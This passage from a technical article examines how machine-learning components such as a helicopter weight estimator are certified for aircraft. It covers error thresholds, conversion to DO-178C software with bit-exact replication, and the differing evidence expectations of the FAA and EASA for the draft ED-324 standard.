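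Averages can also hide large individual errors. Suppose a helicopter has a maximum take-off weight of 5,000 kg, and the network's weight estimate is exactly right for 95 take-offs but 600 kg too low for another five. The average error is only 30 kg, or 0.6%, far below the 3% limit that Valot and colleagues set. They also required the estimates to explain more than 80% of the variation in weight. If the true weights have a standard deviation of 400 kg, the estimates explain about 89% and meet this requirement too. A terrain warning system might still be unsafe on the five flights with large errors. If those errors matter, the requirements also need a limit on individual errors or on how often large ones occur.

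Because the network is frozen, its errors also repeat. If it misses a sign in low winter sun at one airport, every aircraft with the same software will miss that sign whenever the same images recur. The average across all airports could meet the threshold even if crews who use that airport every day get little protection.

### What the surrounding system has to do

The rest of the system has to make the accepted errors tolerable. In Pai's example, pilots remain the main protection because they look for the signs themselves, and the alert helps if they are distracted. The assessment rates a missing alert as minor partly for this reason. If crews came to rely on the alert, that rating would need to be reassessed.

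A monitor can reject inputs that the threshold was never meant to cover. The weight estimator marks its output as invalid when the flight parameters fall outside the ODD according to simple rules. The receiving system could then fall back on the cautious weight that operators use today. This does not help with a wrong estimate inside the ODD, which is still marked as valid.

For a few functions, engineers can find and correct every error in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026) studied this for simplified collision avoidance systems that select their advice from a large table. The tables for the full systems are too big for current avionics, so researchers use neural networks to compress them. Christensen and colleagues compared the network's answers with every entry in the simplified tables and stored the entries it got wrong. In operation,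 the computer checks these corrections before it uses the network.

In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the table's entries. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. At every point in the table, it gave the table's answer, so it needed no accepted error rate there. The method requires a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for camera images, and checking only those points does not prove how the system behaves between them. Wrong collision avoidance advice could also be catastrophic, which would put a real system above the level cap of issue 1.

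Restrictions on use can remove situations that the model handles badly. Belcaid and colleagues noted that their detector could mistake a distant aeroplane for a drone. They treated such cases as rare and suggested keeping them rare by forbidding installation near airports. The detector's accuracy figures would then not apply to one installed beside a runway.

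## Turning a trained model into DO-178C software, and the dispute over evidence

A trained network runs on a development computer, and software engineers must turn it into a program for an aircraft. This work falls in the second V of the W-shaped life cycle, where DO-178C applies. Valot and colleagues worked through it for their helicopter weight estimator, using the draft of ED-324 that EUROCAE released for comment in 2025. They assumed that the safety assessment had assigned the estimator level C, the highest level that issue 1 covers. At that level, DO-178C calls for low-level requirements, a trace to the code and statement coverage.

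### Where the constituent's requirements enter DO-178C

The first V produces requirements for the constituent and a description of the trained model, while DO-178C begins with high-level requirements. Valot and colleagues call the link between the two unclear. They propose that the software team adopt the constituent's requirements unchanged as the high-level requirements, but this is not settled practice.

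The weight estimator has an unusual kind of high-level requirement. For the low-fuel warning, a tester can work out from the requirement what the program should do with any fuel reading. The weight estimator receives 14 flight parameters at 25 moments, or 350 numbers, and no formula gives the right weight for them. Its requirement is therefore that the average error must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. No single estimate can pass or fail this requirement, so a tester has to run the whole test set and calculate the average error.

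Valot and colleagues also put the description of the network among the high-level requirements. Their low-level requirements specified only how to carry out the network's arithmetic, and traced to that description in the ordinary way. Dmitriev and colleagues had used their network as the low-level requirements, which left a break in the trace where level C requires a link.

Nobody can trace the step from "average error below 3%" to the particular weights, but that step now lies between two sets of high-level requirements, where DO-178C does not require a trace. The draft standard's evidence about data and training has to cover it instead. An authority could still object that a network's description explains how the software works, and is therefore design rather than a high-level requirement.

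### An algorithm and a file of weights

The ML model description (MLMD) records the network in ONNX, an open format for exchanging trained models. The network is a long short-term memory network, which reads the 25 time steps once forward and once backward, carrying memory values from each step to the next. A final layer combines the results of the two passes into a weight estimate. The program clears the memory before every estimate, so the same 12 seconds of flight data always give the same answer.

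The team split this description into an algorithm, which becomes source code, and the weights, which become a parameter data item. They expect the weights to change more often than the algorithm, and with this split a retrained network needs a new file but no new code.

Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled out parameter data items for large networks because developers would have to verify all the behaviour the file produces. Valot and colleagues verify less at this stage. They limit the overall size of the weights and show that the program's arithmetic cannot overflow with any file within that limit. Accuracy tests then have to show whether a particular file gives good estimates.

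They checked for overflow with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. The fuel neuron described earlier has weights of 20 and −15 and a bias of 10. With a depth between 0 and 100 cm and a pitch between −20 and +20 degrees, its total is always between −290 and 2,310. A signed 16-bit integer holds values up to 32,767, so the total cannot overflow.

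The network's original design had no such bounds, because one of its functions has no upper limit and feeds its results into the next time step. The team replaced this function and others with clamps, which raise any value below 0 to 0 and lower any value above 1 to 1. Each time step can then add at most 1 to a memory value, so none can exceed 25 by the end. The clamps change the network and may make it less accurate, so Valot and colleagues suggest training it further if it no longer meets the requirement.

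The team wrote the low-level requirements as a model in Scade, a design tool with a qualified code generator. Because the generator is qualified, developers can rely on its output without repeating certain checks, so the team could drop low-level tests of the generated code.

### An exact copy of the trained model

The model description also contains a replication criterion, which sets how far the onboard version may differ from the trained model. Valot and colleagues chose the strictest criterion, which requires the outputs to be identical bit for bit. This let them claim the trained model's accuracy for the onboard version too.

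They built the program in nine ways, using two avionics processors and various compilers, settings and number formats. Eight builds matched the trained model on every test input. The ninth used an instruction called fused multiply-add, which rounds once after multiplying and adding, whereas ordinary arithmetic rounds after each operation.

For example, when calculating 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 to three significant figures, ordinary arithmetic rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 and gives 0.01. The fused instruction rounds only at the end and gives 0.0088, which is more accurate but does not match a model that rounds twice. The team restored the match with a compiler setting that enforces strict arithmetic.

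The matching and non-matching builds used the same algorithm, weights, compiler and processor, and differed only in that setting. A reviewer could have approved each part separately without finding the mismatch, so engineers have to check fidelity after integration.

The problem is harder when the network runs across several items, the case Bezzecchi and colleagues had in mind when they ruled out item-level checks. The accelerator Faure-Gignoux and colleagues studied multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds up the products in 32 bits and reduces the result to 8 bits. If the main processor's program scales the numbers badly, the totals won't fit. Both items could still meet their own requirements while the network gives a wrong answer. The researchers also replaced the accelerator's usual compiler, because it transforms a network in so many ways that engineers struggle to trace the result. Their own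 compiler produces a separate output after each step for engineers to inspect.

Bit-for-bit agreement is limited evidence because the team demonstrated it only on their test inputs, a tiny part of the possible ones. They also published one set of accuracy figures for all nine builds, although a 16-bit build can match only a reference model that rounds the same way. Agreement supports the published accuracy for a build only if the figures came from the reference model that the build matched.

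### What the error means in kilograms

The table converts the error limits and results for an illustrative helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 5,000 kg.

| Requirement | Limit | Result | Limit and result in kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test data | Below 3% | 1.9% | 150 and 95 |
| Average error across the ODD, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% | 157.5 and 100 |
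| Variation in weight explained, test data | Above 80% | 84.9% | |
| Variation in weight explained across the ODD, with 99% confidence | Above 76% | Above 82.8% | |

The 3.15% limit is the 3% limit increased by 5%, the margin the team allowed between the test result and the true average. To check that margin, the team drew 10,000 random resamples from the test errors and measured how much the average varied. The requirement on explained variation rules out an estimator that always reports the average weight, which would score zero.

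These averages are well within the limits, but the team also reported a standard deviation of 0.05 for the size of the error. This fits their other figures if it is measured on the network's output scale, where 0 is the empty weight with crew and 1 is the maximum take-off weight. On that scale, it equals 80 kg if the illustrative helicopter weighs 3,400 kg empty.

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 4% of the estimates would be wrong by more than 250 kg. But an estimator that is wrong by 54 kg on 79% of take-offs and by 250 kg on the other 21% could have the same average and standard deviation. It would also have the same score for explained variation, because that score depends on the average squared error.

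The average also doesn't show the direction of the error. An estimator that is 95 kg too low on every flight has the same average error as one that is 95 kg too low on half its flights and 95 kg too high on the rest. Low estimates are probably worse for a terrain warning system, because a helicopter that is heavier than estimated climbs more slowly than the system predicts.

The network was also required to produce an estimate within one millisecond. Valot and colleagues measured its speed on both processors and concluded that timing was not a difficulty. They timed only the network, not the scaling of its inputs and output. A full DO-178C project would also calculate the worst-case execution time, with margins for effects such as interference from other processor cores.

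### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA wants more evidence of this kind, measured on the finished product. It takes part in the joint committee, but Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that it was concerned about the draft's emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements:

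- **Precision:** how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data.
- **Behaviour:** the model's output, which the FAA calls intended inside the ODD and unintended outside it.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
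- **Data completeness:** whether the modelling data cover the range of valid inputs.

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for these characteristics for each system, then show that the deployed system meets them.

The weight estimator already has requirements for error and confidence, and it marks its output as invalid outside the ODD. Its sensitivity requirement is much narrower than the FAA's description, because it only requires the output to change by less than 0.001 when the inputs change by the smallest step the number format can represent. If altitude runs from 0 to 6,000 metres, that step in a 16-bit format is less than 20 cm, while an altimeter can easily be wrong by several metres. Valot and colleagues wanted to find rounding problems, but an applicant to the FAA would probably also have to test realistic sensor errors.

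The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour has a weakness because it counts a wrong answer inside the ODD only as error. The fuel warning that went silent in a climb would therefore just raise the average error, which could still be low if the test data contained few climbs.

The FAA also favours new methods in its publications. Its *Technical Discipline* profile of its machine learning work states that assuring machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In slides on its research plans, the FAA (2024) listed an alternative framework for software assurance as a topic to explore, and its work on the Overarching Properties fits that plan.

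The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, however, commits it to using existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and to relying on industry standards. The agency could therefore accept the finished standard and ask for further evidence about the deployed model. No public step towards recognising the standard was under way in early autumn 2026. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts of any kind on 28 September.

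### The committee's case for process objectives

SAE International and EUROCAE defended the draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. They argued that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the severity of a failure determines which objectives apply. The cap at level C and the exclusion of online learning keep the remaining risk low while the methods are new. They also called the approach performance-based, because system-level requirements set the thresholds a model must meet.

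The weight estimator's own test provides a better argument for process evidence. The average error of 1.9% is meaningful only if the team kept the test data out of training and the recorded weights were correct. If some of the test data had also been used in training, the measured error would probably have been too low. Running the same test on the finished program would give the same misleading result, so an authority needs records of how the developers handled the data. EASA (2026) argued similarly, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

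Process records also miss some errors, and would not have revealed the rounding mismatch in the ninth build. They are weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary software because no trace connects them to individual weights.

The FAA's objection is therefore a reasonable argument for more measurement, but it does not justify dropping the process objectives. One of the FAA's six characteristics, data completeness, concerns the data used to build the model, and testing the deployed model alone cannot establish it.

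### EASA's conditions and its own rules

EASA is closer to the committee on method, and its main worry was the schedule. It wanted ED-324 in time for RMT.0742, the rulemaking task through which it is applying the EU's AI Act to aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report three conditions for recognising the standard. The standard must continue to apply to both aircraft products and air traffic systems, keep its end-to-end coverage of constituents and models, and reflect a wide range of industry practice, based on several use cases and on experience from research and certification projects.

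ED-324 was still a draft when EASA published its first rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. The proposal refers to the draft standard but does not recognise it. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task, RMT.0742, base the work on the agency's own concept paper, Issue 02. They also provide for general material on acceptable means of compliance, which would be a natural place to recognise the finished standard.

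Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In September 2026, Ryan described this proposal as still to come and said it would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The draft Issue 1 of ED-324 covers neither. EASA's proposal also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

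EASA also expects evidence on subjects that issue 1 omits even for supervised models. These include a workable role for the human user, with training and a way to override the system. EASA's guidance requires explanations suited to the people who use the output, while the FAA's six characteristics do not cover explanation.

For now, applicants have to agree on their evidence project by project. EASA uses special conditions and certification review items based on its concept papers. The FAA uses issue papers, as it did for the Recommended Cruise Level network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may have to repeat certification work for the two authorities, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which the United States and the EU accept each other's certification findings.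 The developers of a weight estimator could probably use the same test data with both authorities, but they would still need to add tests of realistic sensor errors for the FAA and show EASA how the crew would understand and use the estimate.
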